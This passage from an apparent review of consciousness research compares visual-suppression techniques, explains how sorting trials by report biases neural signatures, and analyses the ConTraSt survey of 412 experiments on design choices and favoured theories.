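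| Technique | Where it seems to interrupt processing | Same on seen and unseen trials | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward masking | Return signals within the visual cortex | The target | Often the mask's delay, duration or contrast |
| Attentional blink | Spread from visual to frontal and parietal areas | The target, and sometimes the whole display | How much attention the first target still takes; often the gap between targets |
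| Binocular rivalry | Competition between the two eyes' signals, and later between whole pictures | Both pictures | Which picture the person sees |
| Continuous flash suppression | Similar competition, with one side much stronger | The target | Often which eye gets the flashes, or how strong they are |

People also see different things on "unseen" trials, depending on the method. In rivalry, a person who misses the face sees a house instead, so subtracting unseen from seen trials compares two experiences. In near-threshold presentation, the subtraction compares seeing something with seeing almost nothing. In the attentional blink, the person is still occupied with the first target when the second appears.

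*The role of awareness in shaping responses in human visual cortex* (2023) warns that bright or moving masks evoke strong responses of their own, which can obscure the response to the target and leave after-effects. Stockart and colleagues note that researchers have recently moved towards designs in which the display stays the same, such as near-threshold presentation.

### Ranking the techniques

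Bruno Breitmeyer proposed a tentative ranking of nine techniques in *Psychophysical "blinding" methods reveal a functional hierarchy of unconscious visual processing* (2015). The ones at the top leave the most processing intact:

1. object-substitution masking, in which a sparse mask, such as four dots, stays on after the target has gone;
2. crowding, in which neighbouring shapes make a target at the edge of vision unrecognisable;
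3. the attentional blink;
4. backward masking with a pattern;
5. metacontrast masking, in which the mask surrounds the target without covering it;
6. continuous flash suppression;
7. sandwich masking, with masks before and after the target;
8. suppression by a single flash to the other eye;
9. binocular rivalry between the eyes.

Breitmeyer drew on existing experiments and theoretical arguments, and left open which brain areas the ranks correspond to. That correspondence is loose at best. *Can Contrast-Response Functions Indicate Visual Processing Levels?* (Breitmeyer, Tripathy and Brown, 2018) places rivalry mainly in the primary visual cortex, but cites signs of it as early as the thalamus and as late as the fusiform face area.

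Settings can matter as much as the technique. In *Invisible, but how?*, Dubois and Faivre (2014) introduce a collection of papers on the differences between techniques, but do not rank them. They think the techniques probably let through different amounts of information, but describe the findings on flash suppression as conflicting. One paper in the collection found that faster flashes suppress a picture more deeply, so two laboratories using flash suppression may suppress their pictures to different depths if their flash rates differ.

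Even strong masking leaves a good deal of information about the stimulus in the brain. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021), people could not tell masked faces from masked houses at the highest mask contrast, but a classifier could still distinguish them from activity in early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, and less reliably from areas further forward.

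### The same pictures, hidden in two ways

The most direct way to compare techniques is to hide the same pictures with each. Fogelson, Kohler and colleagues (2014), in *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible*, showed 17 people outline drawings of four faces and four tools for two seconds each during fMRI. The drawings were visible on some trials and hidden on others, either by continuous flash suppression or by chromatic flicker fusion, in which red and green versions alternate so fast that people see only a plain dark-green field. People guessed the category of the hidden drawings at chance with both techniques (49.7 and 49.4 per cent correct).

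A classifier could tell visible faces from visible tools in 12 of 67 brain regions. The researchers then looked for signals from the hidden drawings in those 12 regions.

- Under flash suppression, the classifier succeeded in three regions, all in the occipital lobe.
- Under flicker fusion, it also succeeded in three regions: one in the occipital lobe, the fusiform gyrus, and part of the precentral sulcus in the frontal lobe.
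- Only the lingual gyrus, a low-level visual region on the inner surface of the occipital lobe, appeared on both lists.

Fogelson and colleagues concluded that the two techniques leave different processing intact, but the lists of significant regions exaggerate the difference, because a region can reach significance under one technique and narrowly miss it under the other. When they compared the techniques directly, only the frontal region and the middle occipital gyrus differed reliably.

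Classifier results for the fusiform gyrus under flash suppression depended on the training data. On a scale where 0 means guessing, a classifier trained and tested on suppressed drawings scored 0.05, which by itself suggests that category information was missing. A classifier trained on visible drawings and tested on the same suppressed ones scored 0.28, reliably above chance, so some category information had reached the region. However, the drawings of tools were narrower than those of faces, so the classifiers may have picked up outlines rather than categories.

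Izatt, Dubois and colleagues (2014) matched the two techniques more closely and measured behaviour in *A direct comparison of unconscious face processing under masking and interocular suppression*. Forty-four people decided whether a clearly visible face was famous. A hidden face appeared for 50 ms just before the visible one, and people respond faster if the hidden face shows the same person. The masks were shown either to the same eye as the hidden face (masking) or to the other eye (suppression). No participant reported noticing two techniques.

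Izatt and colleagues analysed trials on which people had seen at most a brief, featureless glimpse. At medium mask contrast, a hidden copy of the same photograph sped up responses by 16 ms under masking and 10 ms under suppression. A different view of the same famous person sped them up by 14 and 13 ms respectively. Only the masking effects were statistically significant, and they describe priming as stronger under masking. But no direct test showed a difference between the techniques, and 14 and 13 ms are nearly the same. The effect under suppression varied more from person to person, which may be why it was not significant.

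Peremen and Lamy (2014), in *Comparing unconscious processing during continuous flash suppression and meta-contrast masking*, found a much larger difference between the two methods. People judged which way an arrow pointed after a barely visible arrow had pointed the same way or the opposite way. Under masking, they answered 49 ms faster when the arrows matched, even on trials when they reported seeing nothing of the first one. Under flash suppression, matching arrows had this effect only when people had seen at least a trace of the first one.

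Peremen and Lamy wanted to avoid a problem in earlier comparisons. People who guess at chance may be just below the threshold of awareness or far below it, and their answers don't show which. A technique that pushes a picture further below the threshold will therefore seem to leave less processing intact, even though a weaker setting might have left just as much. To avoid this, Peremen and Lamy chose settings that let people see the arrow on some trials, and matched the techniques on how often people reported seeing nothing. However, the hidden arrow lasted 24 ms under masking and at least 250 ms under suppression, and the displays differed in other ways. The technique may matter less when the hidden picture has the same duration and strength, as in the experiment by Izatt and colleagues, though that experiment used faces, which may be processed differently from arrows.

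### Equal performance, different brain activity

Noorman and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that "unseen" covers more than one brain state. Earlier comparisons of masking with the attentional blink were flawed because masking usually impaired performance far more. The researchers therefore adjusted the contrast of the mask until 30 volunteers performed equally well under both techniques. The volunteers' confidence was also equally accurate.

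Volunteers watched a rapid stream of shapes and looked for a Kanizsa triangle, an illusory triangle that appears when three "Pac-Man" discs face one another. The second target was either masked or shown 200 or 300 ms after the first, during the attentional blink. The researchers trained classifiers on the EEG response to the first target and tested them on the second.

- At 75 to 95 ms, the classifier read simple differences in contrast about equally well under both techniques.
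- At 200 to 250 ms, it detected the illusory triangle over the back of the head, and did so better during the blink than under masking.
- At 375 to 475 ms, it detected the triangle equally well under both, and its accuracy rose and fell with the volunteers' performance.

The VAN appears between 200 and 250 ms. A laboratory that uses masks should therefore find a larger early difference between seen and unseen trials than one that uses the blink, even if the volunteers perform identically.

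People may perform equally well under masking and the blink but still have different experiences. Visibility ratings in the blink tend to be all-or-nothing, whereas a mask may leave many triangles half-visible. The averages would then match even though individual trials differed, and the researchers analysed all trials together. The late signal is also hard to interpret, because it resembles the P3 and the volunteers had to report the triangle.

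### One face, three signatures

To see how this affects the search for a signature, suppose the brain processes a face in three stages: simple features, the whole face, and its use in memory and decisions. When a volunteer sees the face, activity is 10 at every stage. When she misses it, the remaining activity depends on the technique used to make her miss it.

| Technique | Left at each stage on missed trials | Seen minus missed |
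|---|---|---|
| Flash suppression | 3, 1, 0 | 7, 9, 10 |
| Masking | 9, 3, 0 | 1, 7, 10 |
| Attentional blink | 9, 8, 0 | 1, 2, 10 |

Suppose too that the equipment detects only differences of 5 or more. Three laboratories studying the same experience will then report different signatures. The one using flash suppression will report a signature that begins with simple features, the one using masks will report one that begins with the whole face, and the one using the blink will find only the last stage. If researchers who favour different theories also prefer different techniques, each group could keep finding the signature it expects.

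One remedy is to keep only the differences that appear with every technique. In the example, the smallest differences at the three stages are 1, 2 and 10, so only the last stage remains. This removes prerequisites and consequences found with only some techniques, but not those shared by all of them. If people report the face every time, the effects of reporting remain along with the correlate. If activity at the last stage for a seen face were 2 instead of 10 without a report, the difference would be 2 and no stage would remain.

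Keeping only the brain signatures that hold up across every technique also assumes that people were truly unaware in every "unseen" condition. If Lamme is right, the volunteer in the attentional blink did see the face, and this method would discard the correlate of consciousness.

### Signals that survive a change of sense or technique

The best evidence for a common signal comes from comparing senses. Sanchez, Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding across sensory modalities reveals common supramodal signatures of conscious perception*, recorded MEG from 16 people who tried to detect faint 50 ms touches, sights and sounds, and noticed about half of them. A classifier trained to tell noticed from unnoticed stimuli in one sense also worked on another, mostly from about 300 ms onwards. Part of the signal came from unexpected regions. For example, activity in the visual cortex helped to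 predict whether a person had heard a sound.

The common signal was small. Even in the best regions, accuracy was only about 52 to 54 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The main result held in a second experiment, in which 14 volunteers learned only after the stimulus whether to answer by pressing a button or by not pressing it. This rules out preparation of a movement as the explanation, but not the decision itself. Sanchez and colleagues accept that their conclusions depend on the use of reports and that the network overlaps with attention networks.

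Bachmann, in a 2020 commentary, questioned whether the signal carries any content. The thalamus or brainstem might send the same delayed boost to all the sensory areas whenever a person notices something. Such a boost would look identical for a touch and a sound without broadcasting either. The experiment also used only near-threshold stimuli, so it tested whether a signature holds across senses but not whether it holds across techniques. *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness* made a similar comparison between living and non-living things, and found a common code for visibility in visual, parietal and frontal cortex.

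Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, came closer to testing across techniques. They recorded from five small electrode arrays in four patients' lateral occipital cortex, a region important for recognising objects.

- Under backward masking, neurons at two arrays responded 27 and 45 per cent more strongly to pictures the patients perceived. At one of them a classifier also did better on perceived pictures when the researchers compared trials with similar mask delays, so the mask's timing does not fully explain the result.
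- Under flash suppression, when a face and a place reached different eyes, most activity followed the picture that the patient saw, though some neurons did not.
- In rivalry, the activity also followed the percept, and began to favour the new picture about 1.5 seconds before the patients reported a switch.

The lateral occipital cortex therefore passes a test that has been applied to few regions. The other arrays showed no reliable difference under masking, and one patient skipped flash suppression because neither eye was dominant. The result also does not establish that the activity is a correlate of consciousness, because it could be a prerequisite that every technique shares. In rivalry, the activity changed 1.5 seconds before patients reported a switch, which fits that possibility, although they may also have been slow to report.

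No study appears to have compared all the main techniques in the same people, across the whole brain and without reports. *The Fata Morgana of Unconscious Perception* (2018) observes that researchers' conclusions usually rest on a single technique. Listing only the regions that reach significance in every experiment would be a poor way to compare techniques, because if each of four experiments had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true correlate, all four would detect it only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). A better test would train a classifier to tell seen from unseen trials under one technique and apply it to another, as Sanchez and colleagues did across the senses.

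## Sorting trials and participants into seen and unseen

A classifier trained to recognise seen trials under masking would still depend on people's answers, even if it also succeeded in the attentional blink, because the experimenter uses those answers to decide which trials count as "seen". Researchers call this post hoc sorting because they form the groups after collecting the data. Sorting can produce a difference in brain activity between the groups even if nothing in the brain switches on with awareness. It can also put trials in which people did see the stimulus into the "unseen" group.

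### A difference with no boundary behind it

Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people make uncertain judgments, explains the first problem. In this theory, each trial gives the volunteer some internal evidence that a face appeared. The brain is noisy, so the amount varies, and even a blank screen produces some. She says "seen" when the evidence exceeds the amount she requires, called her criterion. Her sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence on face trials and on blank trials, in standard deviations.

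Suppose the evidence has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on face trials. The face is identical every time, and her criterion is 1. She will report half of the faces, and will also report a face on 16 per cent of the blank trials. Her average evidence on face trials is then:

- seen: 1 + 0.399/0.5 = 1.80
- unseen: 1 − 0.399/0.5 = 0.20

Here 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at the criterion, and 0.5 is the share of trials on each side of it.

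Any brain signal that merely follows the evidence will therefore differ by 1.6 standard deviations between seen and unseen trials. Nothing in the example changes abruptly at the criterion. A trial with evidence of 0.99 is almost the same as one with 1.01, but they end up in different groups. Real recordings contain much else besides the evidence, but even a signal that correlates only 0.3 with the evidence would differ by about half a standard deviation, which 100 trials of each kind would usually reveal.

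The variation comes from inside the brain, so keeping the display identical does not remove it. This weakens Del Cul and colleagues' comparison of seen and missed digits at a single mask delay, but not their S-shaped curve across delays, which they drew without sorting trials. Sergent and colleagues also avoided the problem by looking for a peak in variability without asking which sounds people had heard.

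Awareness itself may grow with the evidence, in which case a signal that follows one would also follow the other. The sorted comparison can't show this, because every process that contributes to the decision, conscious or unconscious, would differ between the two groups in the same way.

### Activity before the stimulus

The criterion also changes from moment to moment, partly with the state of the brain before the stimulus. In 2017 Luca Iemi and colleagues reported that people used a looser criterion when their alpha rhythm was weak just before a trial. They said "seen" more readily, even when no stimulus appeared, but their sensitivity did not change.

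Suppose a slow voltage shift varies from trial to trial before the face appears, and each standard deviation of extra voltage lowers the volunteer's criterion by 0.5. Sorting trials by her answers then also sorts them by voltage, so the seen trials average about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the unseen ones before any face appears.

EEG researchers usually subtract the voltage before the stimulus from the voltage after it. This removes the problem if the shift lasts throughout the trial. If the shift has faded by 300 ms, the subtraction instead creates a difference of 0.7 standard deviations in the opposite direction at that point, about when researchers look for the VAN and the P3b. They can check for this by comparing activity before the stimulus in seen and unseen trials, and by matching the trials on that activity, but matching means discarding data.

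### What a cautious volunteer does to the data

The criterion also differs between people and between experiments. The table repeats the example for three volunteers who have the same sensitivity and see the same faces.

| Criterion | Faces reported | Average evidence, seen | Average evidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (liberal) | 69% | 1.51 | −0.14 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 (cautious) | 31% | 2.14 | 0.49 |

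Blank trials average 0, so a researcher who tested the cautious volunteer would find clear traces of the "unseen" faces and might report unconscious processing. The same researcher would find no such traces in the liberal volunteer.

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect in a simulation and then looked for it in EEG recordings. People watched a rapid stream of line textures, and on three quarters of the trials one texture contained a square. In one condition, an unpleasant tone and a small fine followed each miss, which encouraged people to say "seen". In the other, the tone and fine followed each false alarm, which made them cautious.

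In the first experiment, 16 people pressed a button when they saw a square. In the second, 26 people used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, a common four-point scale from "no experience" to "clear experience". The criterion moved by more than one standard deviation in both experiments, while sensitivity changed by only about 0.3.

The researchers trained a classifier to detect the square from the EEG. After they sorted the trials by response, the classifier worked better in the cautious condition at 266 and 430 ms, but not at 137 ms. This advantage was absent before sorting, so sorting had produced it. It appeared mainly on unseen trials in the first experiment and mainly on seen trials in the second. Further simulations suggested that this difference depends on how sensitive people are to the square, which makes the error hard to predict.

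*Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) defended the scale, which Overgaard helped to develop. Sandberg and Overgaard objected that punishing people for particular answers would distort almost any psychological test. The instructions had also told people to choose the lowest rating only if they were "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, which measures confidence rather than experience. They argued that nearly all comparisons of clearer with less clear experiences remain valid, because the criterion changes the size of a difference but rarely whether there is one.

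Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) replied in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* that they had given only truthful feedback, and that criteria also shift without punishment, for instance when targets become more frequent.

The example above partly supports Sandberg and Overgaard, because the gap between seen and unseen trials stays between 1.60 and 1.65 at all three criteria. But a gap is weak evidence for a signature, because a signal that only tracks the sensory evidence also produces one. The criterion matters most when researchers draw conclusions from the unseen trials alone, such as that a wave or a region responds without awareness.

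Researchers can remove the criterion by showing people two intervals, only one of which contains a stimulus, and asking which interval's answer they would rather bet on. Fahrenfort and colleagues point out that this bet may amount to an ordinary forced choice, and so no longer measure experience.

### People who score zero

Some researchers sort people instead of trials, analysing only those who identify a hidden stimulus no better than chance. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed that these people are often more aware than their scores suggest, because of regression to the mean.

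A test score combines a person's true sensitivity with random error. Someone may score zero because she sees nothing, or because she sees a little and guessed badly that day. Suppose true sensitivity averages 0.5 across the sample with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the test adds error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences, is

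0.3² / (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.36

and the expected true sensitivity of a person who scores zero is

0.5 − 0.36 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.32

Keeping everyone who scored zero or less would select about 16 per cent of the sample, although only about 5 per cent truly have no sensitivity. The selected group would average −0.26 on the test but have a true average sensitivity of 0.23.

Shanks tested the prediction that such people would do better on a second test. In an earlier experiment, 40 people had searched for a letter among others and learned, apparently without knowing it, to find it faster in arrangements that recurred. Afterwards they were asked which quarter of the screen the letter belonged in. On the first half of this test, 14 people scored at or below chance (25 per cent). On the second half, nine of them did better, two did worse and three scored the same. The average score of the 14 rose by 8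 percentage points. The test's reliability was 0.37, about the same as in the example above.

The same error affects trials. Suppose a person sees a stimulus on half of the trials, and noise makes her report wrong 31 per cent of the time, whether or not she saw it. If a signature measures 10 µV when she sees the stimulus and 0 when she doesn't, the trials she reports as seen will average 6.9 µV and those she reports as unseen 3.1 µV. A perfect signature would then also seem to occur without awareness.

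This problem may weaken the evidence that a P3b can follow unseen stimuli. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard found a P3b for red lines after excluding volunteers who detected any in a later test. But some of those who remained may also have glimpsed the lines and missed them in the test by chance.

### The dispute over unconscious arithmetic

Shanks's main target was a 2012 experiment by Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues. They used continuous flash suppression to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and reported that people then read out the correct answer faster than a wrong one. In a separate test, participants judged whether the first digit of the hidden sum was odd or even, and the full sample was right about 65 per cent of the time, well above chance. The researchers therefore excluded 25 of the 42 participants, and the other 17 read out correct answers 15 ms faster than wrong ones.

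Shanks built a model in which a single source of information drives both the speed-up and the awareness test, so no one can show the effect without some awareness. The model's "unaware" participants still showed a speed-up of 11 ms. The real "unaware" participants had a larger effect than the whole sample, which fits his explanation poorly because regression to the mean predicts a smaller one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Shanks attributes it to chance.

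Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the artefact. They argued that it could not inflate an unconscious effect if awareness and the effect were uncorrelated, and that their awareness test was reliable.

Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, replied that the error is in the measurement of awareness, not in the speed-up. The test underestimates the selected people's awareness, but their speed-up is measured fairly, whatever the correlation. Rothkirch and colleagues agreed that researchers can ignore the problem when a test is reliable, but found that many tests are not. In two large collections of data on learning from recurring arrangements, the awareness tests' reliability was about 0.53 and 0.30.

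The correction is small for the arithmetic experiment. With a reliability of 0.8, roughly what Sklar and colleagues reported, a selected group that scored 50 per cent in a sample that averaged 65 per cent would have a true average of about 53 per cent. But in another of the 2012 experiments, the selected "unaware" group scored 52 per cent, which was reliably above chance even without a correction. Sklar and colleagues therefore have a good case that regression to the mean matters less in their data than elsewhere, but their case that the participants were unaware is weak.

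### Remedies and their costs

Shanks would prefer that researchers weaken the stimulus until the whole group performs at chance, rather than select participants. Showing that a group is at chance takes many participants, and practice can make a stimulus visible partway through the experiment. In research on signatures, an experimenter who needs a weaker stimulus for the unseen condition also can't use the same display in both conditions.

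If researchers select participants, Shanks advises using two independent measures of awareness, for example the odd and even trials of one test. They select the group with one half and check with the other whether it still performs at chance. Each half is noisier than the full test, so a group that sees a little can easily appear to be at chance.

Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, compared several remedies and proposed their own, which estimates how large an effect regression alone could produce:

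1. Set a stricter cutoff for awareness if more of the included people score above chance than below it, which suggests that some of them are aware.
2. Treat everyone below the stricter cutoff as unaware, and shuffle the labels of their trials so that any effect they show disappears.
3. Give each person a new, randomly varied awareness score, based on the original score and the number of trials.
4. Select people with the original cutoff, and average their effects.
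5. Repeat this 1,000 times, and accept the real effect only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the results.

They applied the method to simulated data and to experiments from 12 published studies. They could check the reliability of the awareness tests in 18 experiments, and it was above 0.7 in only four. Low reliability does not necessarily mean that a test is bad. If nobody can see the stimulus, participants do not truly differ in awareness, so the test's reliability falls to zero. Corrections that depend on reliability therefore work less well the better the stimulus is hidden.

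In simulations without any unconscious effect, the new method gave false positives no more than 5 per cent of the time, while in some of them the split-half check gave false positives 75 per cent of the time. Among the published experiments, the new method confirmed two of five reported effects. However, it has less statistical power. With 200 trials per person and a sample in which everyone was unaware, it detected a small true effect about 70 per cent of the time, and less often if some people were aware. It also applies only to the selection of participants. Yaron and colleagues did not address the selection of trials, on which most signature experiments depend.

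Another remedy uses Bayes factors to classify each participant. Participants count as unaware only if their answers clearly favour the conclusion that they lack the knowledge, and as undecided if their answers favour neither conclusion. The method's developers applied it to 49 people who had learned which shapes predicted a reward, and classed 20 as unaware, 16 as aware and 13 as undecided. When they classified people using a random half of the trials, the unaware group scored 49.8 per cent on the other half, where chance was 50. But regression to the mean reappeared when they required much stronger evidence, so the result depends on the cutoff. The method also discards many people, and in 15 of the 19 datasets on which Yaron and colleagues tried it, it left at most one unaware participant. In their simulations, it detected fewer than a fifth of the true effects.

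Dienes argues in *When does selecting out conscious trials create regression to the mean?* that researchers who sort trials can calculate how large an effect regression could cause, and that it may be too small to matter. They can then test whether the effect on "unseen" trials stays within that limit. This method keeps all the participants, but the calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of how often people mislabel their own experience, which no one can observe directly.

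Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, reject sorting altogether. Some stimuli are easy to tell apart on average but produce ambiguous evidence on a few trials, which people will call guesses. Selecting those trials does not make the stimulus invisible. Schmidt and colleagues propose varying the stimulus or mask in planned steps, and measuring both how well people can report the stimulus and how strongly it affects them in other ways, such as by speeding a response. If the effect on speed grows while people's reports get worse, a single process is unlikely to explain both. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) similarly concludes that researchers don't need invisible stimuli to demonstrate unconscious processing.

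This approach uses all the data and does not require anyone to be completely unaware. But it brings back changes in the display, and it shows only that two processes differ. It does not identify the trials on which a person was conscious, so it cannot replace the comparison needed to search for a neural correlate.

### People who deny seeing anything

Inattentional blindness experiments usually sort people by asking them once whether they noticed anything unusual. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how well this works in five online experiments with about 25,000 participants. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on one side for 200 ms. Of the 374 people analysed, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6 per cent of those 107 guessed its side correctly when asked.

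That result would arise if about 27 per cent of them knew the side and the others guessed, or if all of them had a little information. A larger experiment asked people how sure they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident they had noticed nothing guessed the side better than chance, so the effect did not come only from people who were unsure.

The researchers also asked the question of people who had been shown no extra object, which let them estimate the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before they reported noticing something. People were cautious and tended to deny noticing anything even when they had some evidence of it, including when the object stayed on screen for five seconds. At that duration, though, the remaining sensitivity of people who denied noticing anything could be slight. In the last experiment, it was equivalent to being right about 52 per cent of the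 time on the object's colour and 55 per cent on its shape.

The researchers interpret this as faint awareness that people underreport, but their data do not rule out that correct guesses rest on unconscious information. Either way, people who report noticing nothing may still have information about the stimulus, so experimenters cannot assume that a group of them provides a clean unaware baseline.

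If the people who missed the squares in the first phase of Pitts's three-phase design did see them faintly, comparing that phase with the second would subtract part of the correlate and make the VAN look weaker than it is. It is unclear how far the online results apply to Pitts's volunteers, who had 240 chances to notice a square rather than one.

People were aware of the squares in both the second and third phases. The case against the P3b rests on comparing those two phases, so it does not depend on this baseline.

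## A survey of 412 experiments: design choices and favoured theories

An experiment's design affects which signature it finds. In *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories* (2022), Itay Yaron, Lucia Melloni, Michael Pitts and Liad Mudrik asked whether design also predicts which theory researchers say their results support. ConTraSt (Consciousness Theories Studies) is a catalogue of experiments that anyone can search online.

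### Building the catalogue

The team covered four theories: global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), integrated information theory (IIT), recurrent processing theory (RPT) and the higher-order theories. They searched a large index of academic papers, up to October 2019, for work that named one of these theories or cited one of twelve key papers, three for each theory. The search returned 6,938 records. They filtered these by language, field and use of a brain-recording method, then closely read the remaining 884 papers. They kept 365, which reported 412 experiments and interpreted the results in light of at least one theory.

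Yaron recorded the methods and findings of each experiment, and which theories its researchers said it supported or challenged. The team did not judge whether those researchers were right. If a paper claimed that very early activity supported GNWT, which expects late activity, they counted it as support. This kept their own opinions out of the catalogue, but some of the claims of support it lists may be mistaken. One person did most of the coding and consulted Mudrik only about doubtful cases.

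### Few experiments challenged a theory

Of the 412 experiments, 224 discussed GNWT, 140 discussed RPT, 101 discussed IIT and 12 discussed the higher-order theories. Some discussed more than one. Only 15 per cent challenged any theory.

Researchers presented 35 per cent of the experiments as tests of a theory's predictions. In another 41 per cent they used a theory only afterwards, to interpret their results, and in the rest they mentioned one in the introduction but derived no hypothesis from it. Only 7 per cent of the experiments tested predictions of more than one theory. The experiments designed as tests challenged a theory more often than the others.

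The selection of papers may have lowered the share of results that challenge a theory. The team excluded 190 papers that mentioned a theory but did not relate their results to it. Researchers have more reason to relate their results to a theory when the results fit, so findings that fit no theory are probably under-represented.

Together, the findings did not favour any theory. When the team combined the brain areas from all the experiments, almost the entire brain seemed to take part in conscious perception. When they grouped the experiments by the theory they supported, they got four different maps, each largely matching its theory's predictions. The timing of the proposed correlates showed a similar pattern, and the table gives their average time after the stimulus.

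| Theory supported | All experiments | Experiments designed to test the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GNWT | 290 ms | 340 ms |
| RPT | 246 ms | 228 ms |

Experiments designed as tests challenged theories more often, yet produced timings closer to the theories' predictions. One explanation is that the team recorded the earliest time each paper gave, which was sometimes the start of a period the researchers had chosen in advance. Someone testing GNWT may measure only from 300 ms onwards, and the catalogue will then show a late correlate regardless of any earlier activity. Part of the difference therefore reflects when researchers measured. Researchers also labelled signals loosely, reporting the P3 anywhere from 130 to 908 ms after the stimulus.

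### Predicting the theory from the methods

The team then trained a random forest to predict which theory an experiment supported from its methods alone. A random forest is a program that builds many decision trees and combines their answers. Each tree is a chain of simple questions, such as whether the participants gave a report or whether the researchers measured connections between brain areas. The team left out methods that largely duplicated others, as well as the higher-order theories, which had too few experiments.

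For each experiment, the classifier predicted separately whether the results supported GNWT, IIT and RPT. The team trained it on 411 experiments, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every experiment had been the test case.

A program that used an experiment's methods to predict whether it supported a given theory was right 80.3 per cent of the time. Chance is above 50 per cent because experiments support some theories more often than others. If a quarter of all experiments support a theory, always answering "no" for that theory will be right 75 per cent of the time. The best guesses without any information about methods would have been right 67.6 per cent of the time, so knowing the methods removed about 39 per cent of the errors.

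The team measured how much each choice mattered by shuffling its values among the experiments, one choice at a time, and checking how much worse the classifier became. Four choices mattered more than a random variable added for comparison. The table lists them in order of importance, with the percentage of experiments that supported each theory.

| Choice | GNWT | IIT | RPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or content of consciousness | content, 73% | state, 79% | content, 97% |
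| Report or no report | report, 58% | no report, 85% | report, 80% |
| Measured connectivity between areas | 37% | 64% | 13% |
| Asked people about their experience | 44% | 16% | 51% |

The first two choices overlap heavily, because people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia cannot report anything. The classifier therefore succeeds largely because researchers whose results support IIT mostly compare states such as waking and sleep, while the others mostly compare seen and unseen stimuli.

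The disputes over the P3b and the VAN are about content, so it matters more whether methods still predict the favoured theory among content experiments alone. The team tested this for GNWT and RPT. A classifier given only the recording technique was right 62.7 per cent of the time, against 56.7 per cent by chance. One given only the experimental paradigm, such as masking or rivalry, reached 61 per cent, which was not reliably better than chance after correction for multiple tests. These classifiers had less information and fewer experiments to learn from than the main one, so they may have missed a stronger link. But the evidence that design choices determine which theory an experiment supports is much weaker within research on content than one would conclude from the 80 per cent figure.

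### Three explanations

Confirmation bias is one explanation for the link between design choices and favoured theories. In *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, a commentary on the survey, Cleeremans points out that designing an experiment to refute your own theory takes courage, especially when your standing depends on that theory. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2024), in *Quantifying empirical support for theories of consciousness*, says that for about two decades supporters of almost every theory have concentrated on collecting evidence for their own. Bias can also affect how people interpret existing evidence. *Comparing theories of consciousness* describes two reviews that covered much the same evidence on where the neural correlate lies but reached opposite conclusions, a disagreement that different designs cannot explain.

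A second explanation, which Cleeremans prefers for the classifier result, is that the theories are about different things, so each group rightly picks a design that shows the phenomenon it wants to explain. For example, a theory of why consciousness disappears in deep sleep would reasonably draw its support from studies of sleep.

But at a public debate in 2022, which Mudrik and colleagues later wrote up, all the speakers said that their theories should explain both the state and the content of consciousness. By 2025 the catalogue had grown to 503 experiments, and 81 per cent of those on IIT still concerned state, while 97 per cent of those on RPT concerned content. The difference in subject matter therefore reflects what laboratories study rather than what the theories are meant to cover.

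The speakers also disagreed about which stimuli people are conscious of. According to Dehaene and the higher-order theories, people are not conscious of a stimulus they fail to notice while busy with another task. Lamme disagrees. Melanie Boly, speaking for IIT, thought that people might experience some simple features of such a stimulus without experiencing what kind of thing it is. As a result, one laboratory's unconscious baseline is a trial that another laboratory considers a conscious experience the person could not report. The two would disagree about what the experiment had compared even if they agreed on every measurement.

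This does not explain all the choices in the table. RPT holds that people can see things they cannot report, so its supporters have the most reason to avoid reports. Yet 80 per cent of the experiments that supported it used reports. Habit, or the convenience of asking people what they saw, probably matters too.

The third explanation is that positive results are easier to publish. Cleeremans notes that negative findings have become rarer in many sciences and that journals often reject papers reporting null results. ConTraSt contains only published papers, so it omits any results that researchers never published. Suppose that 40 of every 100 experiments go against a theory, and that researchers publish 80 per cent of the favourable results but only 20 per cent of the others. Journals would then contain 48 favourable results and 8 unfavourable ones, so 14 per cent would challenge the theory,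 close to the 15 per cent in the survey. However, selective publication on its own does not explain why an experiment's methods predict which theory it supports, since it would affect every design in the same way.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, so further evidence could separate them.

- If selective publication is the main cause, experiments that journals accept before anyone knows the results should challenge theories much more often than ordinary papers do.
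- If the theories describe different phenomena, each proposed signature should appear reliably with its own kind of design, even when supporters of a rival theory run the experiment.
- If confirmation bias is the main cause, analysts who don't know which theory is at stake should find contrary results in the original recordings that the papers left out or played down.

Experiments designed to test theories challenged them more often than the other experiments did. If challenges were rare simply because each theory is right about its own phenomenon, there should have been no such difference. This suggests that some of the agreement in the other experiments comes from researchers choosing a theory after seeing their results, although an experiment that tests no prediction also has less chance of contradicting one.

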